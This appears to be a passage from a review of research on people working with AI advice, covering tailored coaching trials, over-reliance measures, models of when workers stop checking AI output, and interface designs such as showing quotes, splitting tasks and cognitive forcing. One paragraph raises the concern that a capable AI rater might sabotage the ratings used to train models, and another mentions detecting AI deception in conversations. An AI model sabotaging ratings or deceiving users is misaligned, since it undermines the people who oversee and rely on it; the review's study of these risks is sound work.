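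The 7% gain among experienced workers is unusual in these studies. A trainer can tell a newcomer about pension rules and a veteran about hedging, whereas a suggested reply gives both the same help. The trainers may also have prevented overload by choosing what to mention, though Fouarge and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence is less firm than one might expect from the number of calls. The company introduced the system in four teams at two times and used a fifth team for comparison. Each team had its own trainer, so a few good trainers could account for some of the difference. Many people in the comparison team were so experienced that they no longer took the ordinary training, although the results were similar when the researchers left these people out.

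### Suggestions based on expert teachers

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) developed *Tutor CoPilot*, a tool for tutors who teach mathematics by text chat. They started with recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to pupils' mistakes, and turned this reasoning into instructions for a language model. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose another teaching strategy.

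In a study at a US tutoring company, researchers randomly gave about half of 783 tutors access to an AI tool. The tutors, who had about two years' experience on average, worked with 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 over seven weeks. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of a lesson before moving on. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool, compared with 62% with other tutors.

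Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, with their pass rate rising from 56% to 65%, about the same as for pupils of higher-rated tutors without the tool. For pupils of the least experienced tutors, it rose from 61% to 68%. Wang and colleagues also classified more than 240,000 of the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning, while the others more often gave generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!"

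Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the pupils and had to simplify them. The pupils' scores on the end-of-year test did not improve significantly. But pupils changed tutors between sessions, and many had some tutors with the tool and some without it, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a lasting benefit.

### Business advice in Kenya

The most open-ended task was running a small business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, while the others got a standard business guide. The assistant answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the average user received about 24 in total.

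On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But its effect was 0.27 standard deviations greater for entrepreneurs who had been performing above the median before the trial than for those below it. The stronger group gained about 15% and the weaker group lost about 8%. The loss is more certain than the gain, which narrowly missed statistical significance because profits vary so much among successful businesses.

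Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice. A model trained to predict from the questions which group a person belonged to did no better than chance. The two groups differed in which advice they acted on. Weaker entrepreneurs who had the assistant were 11.8 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, against a base rate of 39%. Stronger ones described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding other sources of power during blackouts.

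A price cut that brings in no new customers lowers profits, so generic advice could explain the losses. Otis and colleagues did not test this directly. They found the pattern by searching entrepreneurs' descriptions of their changes for certain words, and the entrepreneurs also reported their own revenue and profit. The follow-up lasted only two months, which may be too short for advertising to pay off.

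### When advice helps the weakest and when it helps the strongest

| Study | What the worker received | Who gained most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies learned from successful chats | The least skilled and newest |
| Ni and colleagues | A suggested diagnosis and solution | The lowest-rated; the top-rated did worse |
| Luo and colleagues | Full AI feedback on past conversations | The middle-ranked |
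| Fouarge and colleagues | AI findings passed on by a trainer | The newest, with smaller gains for others |
| Wang and colleagues | Suggested replies based on expert teaching | The lowest-rated and least experienced |
| Otis and colleagues | Several business ideas for each question | The already successful; the others did worse |

Live advice on narrow, repeated tasks helped the weakest performers most, while advice on an open problem helped the strongest most. One explanation is that skill at choosing among suggestions matters more when more of them are bad. Suppose a good suggestion raises someone's results by 10% and a bad one lowers them by 10%. If 90% of the suggestions are good, a person who picks at random gains 8% on average, and a person who always picks well gains 10%. If only 40% are good, the person who picks at random loses 2% on average, and the person who always picks well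 still gains 10%.

Having to choose among several replies did not hurt the weaker tutors because every reply *Tutor CoPilot* offered followed a strategy that experienced teachers use, so even a poor choice was probably decent. By contrast, "Lower your prices" is good advice for some Kenyan shops and ruinous for others, and only the owner can tell which.

In the sales experiments, even though the task was narrow, bottom-ranked agents gained little extra from the AI until the researchers reduced the amount of feedback. These agents had the most to learn. Workers can use a suggested reply at once, but they have to understand and remember feedback on a past call, then apply it to the next customer.

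The Kenyan trial also differs from the others in ways unrelated to how open the problem was. The assistant's only information about the business was what the entrepreneur typed. It had not learned from successful Kenyan firms the way the support assistant had learned from successful chats. Profit also has no obvious ceiling, while a customer-service worker who already answers well has little room to improve. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some entrepreneurs a short list of measures that had already worked for similar businesses. If the weaker entrepreneurs then gained, the trouble lay more in the quality of the advice than in the openness of the problem.

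### Few studies isolate the tailoring

To measure the effect of tailoring itself, a trial has to compare tailored advice with equally good general advice. Most of these studies compare workers who had an assistant with workers who didn't, so their gains combine the effects of tailoring and of having any AI help. The Kenyan control group did get a guide with general advice, but only one of the 640 entrepreneurs mentioned it when describing changes to their business, so it was a weak comparison for the assistant.

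The call-centre training study comes closest to isolating the effect of tailoring. The same trainer coached workers personally before and after the change, but had better information about each person afterwards. But knowing that software analysed every call might also have made workers more careful. The experiment with restricted feedback isolates one kind of tailoring, the amount of feedback, but only for bottom-ranked agents. The experiment by Tong and colleagues separates the quality of AI feedback from people's reaction to its source, but both the AI and the managers gave personal feedback, so it doesn't compare personal with generic feedback.

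Some of the gains from tailored advice may come from spreading good practice to everyone. In the online science courses, the best single hint for each question did about as well as hints chosen for each student. The support assistant's suggestions included phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which would suit almost any customer. A company could measure how much tailoring adds by giving some new staff the assistant and others a sheet of the best replies to common problems.

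## Why workers follow wrong instructions

Most of the advice in the call-centre trials was good, so workers who followed it usually did better. But workers who accept every suggestion will also accept the bad ones. Anyone who uses an imperfect AI will follow some bad advice, so researchers need a way to decide how much a worker can follow before they are relying on the AI too heavily.

### Three tests for relying too much

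Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, describe three tests that researchers use. Under these tests, people rely on an AI too much if they:

- accept its advice more often than it is right
- accept a larger share of its wrong advice than of its right advice
- give up right judgements for wrong advice more readily than they give up wrong judgements for right advice

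The tests can give different results. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. Three people each answer every question on their own, see the advice, and then give a final answer.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accepts advice more often than the AI is right? | Yes (100% against 80%) | No (78% against 80%) | No (78% against 80%) |
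| Accepts wrong advice more often than right advice? | No (100% of each) | Yes (90% against 75%) | No (50% against 85%) |
| Gives up right judgements more readily than wrong ones? | No (100% of each) | No (0% against 50%) | Yes (50% against 40%) |
| Final answers right | 80 | 62 | 78 |

The row on giving up judgements depends on what each person thought before seeing the advice. The AI was wrong on 20 questions. Ben had already made the same mistake on 18 of them, so the advice didn't mislead him, and he kept his correct answers on the other two. Cara had answered all 20 correctly on her own, but dropped 10 of those answers after seeing the advice. On 20 other questions, where she was wrong and the AI was right, she took its advice only 8 times.

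Each test picks out a different person, and Ana, who accepts everything, ends up with the most right answers.

Researchers haven't settled on one test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, and about half checked only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. That check can't distinguish Ben's coincidence from Cara's mistake. Most of the others looked at whether people changed their minds. Two used a scheme that includes the label "beneficial over-reliance", for someone who drops a wrong answer in favour of the AI's right one.

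In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered before they saw the advice. That design rarely suits studies of guidance, because a nurse scanning a heart for the first time has no earlier judgement to give up. Researchers have to measure the effect of wrong instructions on such beginners by comparing those who got them with those who didn't.

### When checking is not worth the effort

People can follow wrong instructions without being careless or gullible. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker who may still stop checking the AI's work. The worker chooses whether to do a task or delegate it to the AI and, after delegating, how hard to check the result. Checking harder catches more errors but takes more effort. A worker who finds an error redoes the task without the AI.

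The worker's net gain from checking with effort s is

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + l) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

where

- p_a is the chance that the AI is right
- b is what the worker gains from a right result, and l is what they lose from a wrong one
- p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by redoing it, and C_w is the cost of redoing it
- φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that this much effort catches, and C_v(s) is what the effort costs

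A worker who has delegated the task checks the result only if some level of effort makes Φ positive.

A simpler version is easier to work through. The AI is right with probability p. A worker who checks catches a share a of its errors and fixes them at no extra cost. A right result is worth 10 to the worker, and checking costs 1. Checking raises the chance of a right result by (1 − p)a, so it pays only if

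10(1 − p)a > 1

The table shows the share of correct results from two workers who follow this rule. One catches 60% of errors, and the other, who might be a non-expert, catches 20%.

| AI is right | Worker who catches 60% of errors | Worker who catches 20% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 78% (checks) | 56% (checks) |
| 50% | 80% (checks) | 50% (doesn't check) |
| 80% | 92% (checks) | 80% (doesn't check) |
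| 85% | 85% (doesn't check) | 85% (doesn't check) |
| 95% | 95% (doesn't check) | 95% (doesn't check) |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the more skilled worker gains 10 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 1.2 from checking, which is more than checking costs. When the AI improves to 85%, the gain falls to 0.9, so the worker stops checking and the quality of the work falls from 92% to 85%. The less skilled worker stops checking once the AI is right half the time.

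Employers often lose more from a mistake than workers do. If a right result is worth 100 to the employer and the AI is right 85% of the time, a check by the more skilled worker is worth 100 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 9 to the employer, and a check by the less skilled worker is worth 3. The employer would want both workers to check, but neither has enough reason to.

The simple version assumes that anyone who spots an error can fix it, which overstates what non-experts can do. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who spots an error has to redo the task. Suppose a non-expert succeeds at this half the time and the attempt costs 2. Catching an error is then worth only 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. Someone who catches 20% of errors would gain at most 0.6 from a check that costs 1, so checking would not be worthwhile even if the AI were always wrong.

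Workers' behaviour in the full model also changes suddenly, so a slight improvement in the AI or in a worker's skill can end checking altogether. Getting better at checking can even lower quality, because a worker may start delegating a task they used to do well by hand before they can check the AI's output well enough.

Workers who overestimate the AI stop checking sooner. If the more skilled worker believes the AI is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%, they expect to gain only 0.6 from checking, so they stop, and quality is 80% instead of 92%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents another model and concludes that firms reliably gain from correcting such overestimates. Workers gain little from the correction when the AI system is very small or very large, so they may not seek it out.

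Experience with AI may not correct these beliefs either. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. Using it on just two tasks increased this overestimate and led them to use AI more often afterwards.

These models show what could happen, but there is less evidence on how often it does. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one radiologist's readings of 38 X-ray cases. Working alone, the radiologist got every finding right in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the radiologist with the AI did so in 15, in about a third less time. This fits a worker who saves effort and loses some quality, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The research reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives the models broader support, because people follow wrong advice less often when a right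 answer matters more to them. They are more careful, for example, with an email to their boss than with judging the mood of a tweet.

### Errors that careful reading misses

The usefulness of a check depends on how many errors the worker can catch. The data-analysis study by Ma and colleagues suggests that workers can miss nearly all of them. Eleven professionals handed in a circular model, one that in effect predicted its own definition, and none of them noticed the flaw, although four were data-science experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it.

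Reading the output closely wasn't enough to catch errors. Two designers who did so, one of them line by line, scored 38% for validity, below the non-expert average of 50%. One of them said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Two other participants had the AI check its own work, and both handed in complete notebooks that still contained the circular error.

After the main task, all participants reviewed a prepared plan and analysis without AI, both containing planted errors. More than half of the participants spotted most of the errors visible in the text. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software being studied. Almost nobody caught the errors that required comparing a claim with the data. The analysis reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, next to a paragraph explaining what a negative correlation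 would mean, and no participant objected.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task. Those who began by pasting the brief into the AI produced notebooks that were 82% complete and 51% valid on average. Those who first explored the data and broke the problem up produced notebooks that were 18% complete and 65% valid. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid work. The evidence for this is weaker, because the validity scores differ much less than the completeness scores, and with so few participants the gap could be chance. The difference in validity between participants who understood their work well and those who didn't (62% against 51%) was not significant.

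Workers who trusted the AI more were also more confident, but their notebooks were no better. Distrust did not protect workers either. The designer who couldn't pick out issues was the participant least comfortable with delegating, but she delegated anyway. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." Someone who can neither do a task nor judge the result has little choice but to follow the AI's instructions.

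People who know the work can also be misled. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants doing their usual kind of work. Of these, 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, and the sales spreadsheet alone suggested a different brand. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 got it wrong when given only the instructions and the files.

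| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The graders who scored coherence did not know which recommendation was right. They gave higher scores to the consultants with GPT-4, even among those who had recommended the wrong brand. A client who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have preferred those from the GPT-4 group, which recommended the wrong brand most often.

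The prompting overview seems to have made things worse, though the difference between the two groups using GPT-4 was only weakly significant (P = 0.08). The same overview slightly improved the work of other consultants, who used GPT-4 to develop and market a new shoe, a task it was good at. People who learn to get more out of an AI may also rely on it more when it is wrong.

The brand question was a single task, chosen so that the AI would fail, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The experiment is evidence of what skilled people do with a convincing wrong answer, but it can't show how often a current AI would give them one.

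### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A worker who can't check an instruction can still stop and ask someone. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely decline to answer a question once an AI has offered them an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Web pages seldom mention such details, and the language model used got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had no AI. In most of the experiments, the others could choose whether to ask it.

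In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Since the people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out, as Cara does in the table above.

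The AI also led people to overestimate how much they knew. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI or money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these experiments, they got a reminder of the payments before every question.

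| | No AI, no payments | No AI, payments | AI, no payments | AI, payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Payments made people with AI somewhat more careful. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, instead of 5.3, and did better. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the table, paid participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. Results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

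Participants' choices made sense given what they believed. If a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering pays off on average for anyone who is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 73.5% sure on average, so by their own estimate they should have answered. They had misjudged the AI, much like the worker in the checking model who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time.

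Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong, and they note that following AI advice is usually rational. They did not test advice that is mostly right, in which case answering more often would be an improvement. Their results matter most for work where the AI occasionally fails without any sign of it, and where a worker who said "I don't know" would have brought a supervisor over.

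### Misjudging one's own ability

Whether a worker should follow an AI's instruction depends on how good the worker's own judgement is, as well as the AI's. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how well people know the quality of their own judgement. They asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and estimate the probability that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

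Caplin and colleagues call people calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 75% sure on average but right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Among people working without the AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and 79.5% of them were overconfident.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate alone gained more, as in many other studies. But among people who were equally accurate alone, those who knew their own ability better also gained more, by about 1.4 points for a one standard deviation improvement in calibration. The researchers estimate that people with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points.

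Underconfidence did the most harm on photographs where the AI was wrong, presumably because underconfident people deferred to it. The overconfident majority tended to rely on the AI too little, and their overconfidence did the most harm where the AI was right, because they overruled it. Over-reliance in this experiment was therefore mainly a problem for the underconfident minority.

The least able participants were also among the worst at judging their own ability. The AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, measured as the spread of the middle half of scores. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had known their own ability exactly, but they did not test this by training people to judge themselves better.

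A similar pattern appears among professionals, but the effects are small. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph experiment, analysed data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their accuracy by 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. This link was no longer significant when calibration was scored in other ways. It is also only an association, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge themselves would help.

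In the film experiments, people judged their own limits accurately until the AI gave them an answer. Workers may therefore need to know the AI's limits as well as their own.

### When following the AI is the best policy

For many non-experts, relying on AI too much may be less of a danger than relying on it too little. In the photograph experiment, the AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of the people who had its help would have done better by copying its estimates.

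Suppose a non-expert gets a task right 40% of the time alone, and an AI gets it right 85% of the time. If the worker can't tell good instructions from bad, overruling the AI lowers their chance of being right from 85% to 40%. They do best by following every instruction, including the 15% that are wrong. A researcher who counted only the wrong instructions would find that the worker followed all of them, even though that was the worker's best policy.

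Under the checking model, non-experts also gain less from checking. When the AI is right 85% of the time, checking would raise quality by 9 points, to 94%, for a worker who catches 60% of errors, but by only 3 points, to 88%, for one who catches 20%. The BCG consultants were right 84.5% of the time without AI, so following wrong AI answers could lower their accuracy much more than a beginner's.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI itself. The expected loss from following the AI blindly comes from the tasks where it does more harm than good, which a better-informed user would avoid. Knowing which tasks to avoid is worth less as the AI becomes more reliable.

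Whether a worker should follow the AI depends on its accuracy at the task in hand, which can be far from its average. Suppose it is always right on 19 kinds of task and always wrong on a twentieth. A worker who does equal numbers of each and always follows the AI would be right 95% of the time, but one who does only the twentieth kind would always be wrong. GPT-4 was good at developing a shoe and bad at choosing a brand, although BCG had designed both tasks as typical consulting work. A beginner is even less likely to know in advance whether the AI will be good at their task.

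Workers who use the same AI are also likely to make the same mistakes. Eleven people in the study by Ma and colleagues made the same circular error because the AI made it by default. If they had each worked alone, they would probably have made different mistakes, and a colleague comparing their results might have noticed that something was wrong. But an expert who finds a shared error can fix it for everyone at once.

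The comparison between following the AI and working alone also leaves out stopping to get help. Suppose that a right result gains G, a wrong one loses L, and stopping gains and loses nothing. Following is better than stopping only if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong result loses as much as a right one gains, as in the film experiments, the AI needs to be right more than half the time. If it loses 99 times as much, the AI needs to be right more than 99% of the time. So an assistant that is right 95% of the time is good enough for a worker labelling parcels that customers can easily return, but not for one wiring a machine that could injure someone.

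## Ways to keep the worker checking

Someone wiring a machine needs a way to catch the few instructions that are wrong. Under the checking model, workers check only when the errors they expect to catch are worth more than the effort. Designers can make checking easier by showing evidence or splitting the work into smaller parts. They can make it harder to skip by building it into the workflow or withholding the answer. They can also program the assistant to flag advice that needs checking. Most tests have used online participants working at a screen, so the results apply more directly to office work than to hands-on tasks such as scanning a heart.

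### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which helps people judge whether a statement is true: seeing an AI's sources, its reasoning, its conclusion, or all three. They built an AI that searches the web, picks out quotes, reasons about them and rates a sentence as accurate or not. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and online participants working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

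The AI also gave each rating a confidence score, based on how often its 50 attempts agreed. On the 280 sentences where the score was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and people did better without it. Separate groups of about 72 people then rated such sentences, with each group shown different parts of the AI's work.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
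| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (could be chance) |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

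Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Only the quotes raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Everyone with AI help saw warnings that the information could mislead them, but these did not prevent over-reliance on the verdicts.

A quote gives people something to check without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's quotes may still be sound when its conclusion is wrong. However, quotes can leave people relying on the AI somewhat too little. People shown quotes misjudged about 21% of the sentences that the AI had right, compared with 14% when they were shown the reasoning and verdict.

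Whether hiding the verdict improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Assuming people who see the verdict are right 45% of the time when the AI is wrong, an AI that is right 60% of the time would lead to 73% accuracy if people see quotes instead of the verdict, and 70% if they see the verdict. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the figures would be 78% and 82%. The two approaches break even when the AI is right about 74% of the time, and above that, hiding the verdict would lead to more mistakes in total.

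People who supervise AI face the same problem. Companies train and test their models partly on human ratings, and the models increasingly write about subjects the raters don't know well. Like non-expert workers, these raters need an AI's help to judge an answer. But a rater who just accepts the AI's verdict adds nothing to it, and training could then reward answers that only look right. Jain and colleagues also argue that companies should not rely fully on AI raters, because a capable AI might learn to sabotage the ratings.

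The benefit of the quotes disappeared with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quotes no longer helped on the hard sentences, and people who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, did significantly worse than people without help. An assistant may therefore need to show less as its users improve.

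### Splitting the work into parts

A long piece of work is hard to check partly because an error could be anywhere in it. If the AI splits the work into parts that each do one clear job, people can check them one at a time. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers repair flawed programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. The 11 experts could solve the hardest problems on LeetCode, a practice site. The other 19 could solve medium problems but few hard ones, so they were less skilled but not beginners.

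People are poor at predicting which way of splitting a program will help. Their guesses were right 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Wen and colleagues therefore measured it, by adding up how good the program was at each moment of the repair:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests until someone fixes it and all of them afterwards, and the session lasts 60 minutes. A fix after 10 minutes gives a value of 0.2 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 52, and a fix after 40 minutes gives 0.2 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 28. The researchers gave language models examples of splits with high and low values, along with programmers' comments on them. The models used these examples to criticise a new split, rewrite it and pick the best version.

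| Share of programs fully repaired | Program as GPT-4 wrote it | Program after the AI split it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker programmers | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% |

With the split programs, the weaker programmers gained 33.3 points, or 125% of the 26.7-point gap between them and the experts, and so overtook the unaided experts. The experts also gained 33.3 points with the split programs, so the gap between the groups stayed the same. In one program, the AI had put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. The split helped mainly on the hard problems and barely on the easy ones.

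Contest programs come with tests that show immediately whether a repair has worked, but most office work has no such tests. Today's models can also solve many contest problems without human repair, so the method now matters more than the scores. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar result for data analysis, where people found the AI's work easier to verify and steer after software split it into editable subgoals and assumptions. This might have helped the professionals who handed in circular models, because an assumption is easier to question on its own line than inside the code.

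Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried splitting on a much wider range of questions, from science problems and long documents to spotting deception. The study used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. On the questions where the model was least confident, people alone got 28.4% right and the AI alone got 37.7%.

Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and 38.3% of their answers were right. Their accuracy was 17.4 points higher than without help on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points higher on questions it had answered wrongly, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though where the AI was wrong, its suggestions mostly failed to help and didn't lower accuracy on average. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion,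 even when the second was right.

Other participants used a method called subtask delegation. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and gave the participant those where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. It then combined its own answers and the participant's into a final one. The method did not help more where the AI had been right than where it had been wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people answering the smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers, although they describe the method as showing those answers on the screen.

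Splitting a question into smaller ones can also leave out the main issue. When judging whether an AI was deceiving someone in a conversation about gardening, for example, GPT-5-mini would write smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Delegation raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents, but lowered it by 41.7 points on one set of difficult science questions and made no difference on detecting deception. Each of these results is based on about 30 questions or fewer.

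### Workflows that lay out the task

A beginner may not know what a complete piece of work contains, and so may not notice what is missing. A structured workflow can supply this, as the map of essential topics did for students in the Texas experiment. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested the idea with 800 online participants, who prepared to negotiate food deliveries with a militia commander controlling access to a refugee camp. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, using one of four interfaces assigned at random:

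- the documents and a notepad
- the same with an open-ended chatbot
- a chatbot with a finished AI analysis, arranged under headings from a professional negotiators' manual, such as what each side wants and where the two agree
- a chatbot with the same headings left empty, which the AI filled in as the conversation went on

Participants then answered written questions without the AI or the documents, though they could consult their notes and saved material. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points a good answer should include. An AI grader counted how many of these points each person covered, and the researchers had checked its grading against the negotiators' own.

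People with any of the AI interfaces covered 3.65 percentage points more than people without AI. Those with either structured interface covered 2.36 points more than those with the open chatbot. Both gains are small, though statistically significant. People given headings that gradually filled in covered 3.19 points more than those given the finished analysis (P = 0.06), and people found the headings less effort to use.

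Without AI, people with more negotiating experience prepared better, scoring 2.62 points higher for each step up a four-level experience scale. Experience no longer predicted quality under any of the three AI interfaces. This could mean that beginners caught up, or that experienced people contributed less than they could have. The analysis is exploratory, and the researchers had not sought out professional negotiators, so it doesn't show that AI makes professional experience worthless. The score also reflects whether someone mentioned a point, not how well they would handle it in a negotiation.

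The headings changed what participants asked about but did not lead them to check the AI's work. Participants with headings asked more about the commander's position and possible deals, and less often asked for summaries. Across all the AI interfaces, only 72 of 2,992 messages (2.4%) asked the AI to verify, defend or correct anything. People with AI also did no better at naming the risks of the deal they proposed. Structured workflows may direct attention to the topics in their headings and away from everything else.

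Participants with AI felt less ownership of the result, and those with the structured interfaces felt the least. The analysis included only 800 of the 1,712 people who started, and completion rates ranged from 44.9% to 54.6% across the four groups, which could have distorted the comparison.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to stop and think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation use similar devices, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, while others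 met one of three obstacles:

- They had to answer before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.
- They had to click a button to see it.

The researchers pooled the three for their main analysis. A follow-up comparison found no detectable differences between them.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
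| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its advice. Forcing also seems to have caused some under-reliance. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have lost about 5 points on the questions the AI got right.

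Participants rated the forced versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide here too. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from forcing, though they may need it least.

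Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations are not a reliable substitute, because in five studies with 731 people, also cited there, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone, as the checking model predicts.

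*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that fixed obstacles in a chatbot sometimes only frustrated people, and suggests that an obstacle that helps people develop ideas may get in the way when they are looking something up. People can also spend a delay doing something else instead of thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) therefore proposes unlocking the AI's help only after the person has engaged with the task. It cites an experiment in which writers who worked out ideas alone before getting AI help produced more original ideas than writers who had the help from the start.

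The people who most need an obstacle may also resist it most. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a designer who had copied the AI's output word for word rejected every attempt to slow them down. One response is to put obstacles only in front of people who over-rely on the AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's rate of over-reliance stays stable through a session but that personality tests can't reliably predict it, so software would have to learn it from how the person works. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues choose the kind of help according to each person's rate of over-reliance. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people learn different strategies depending on which kind of help they saw earlier, which would complicate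 this approach.

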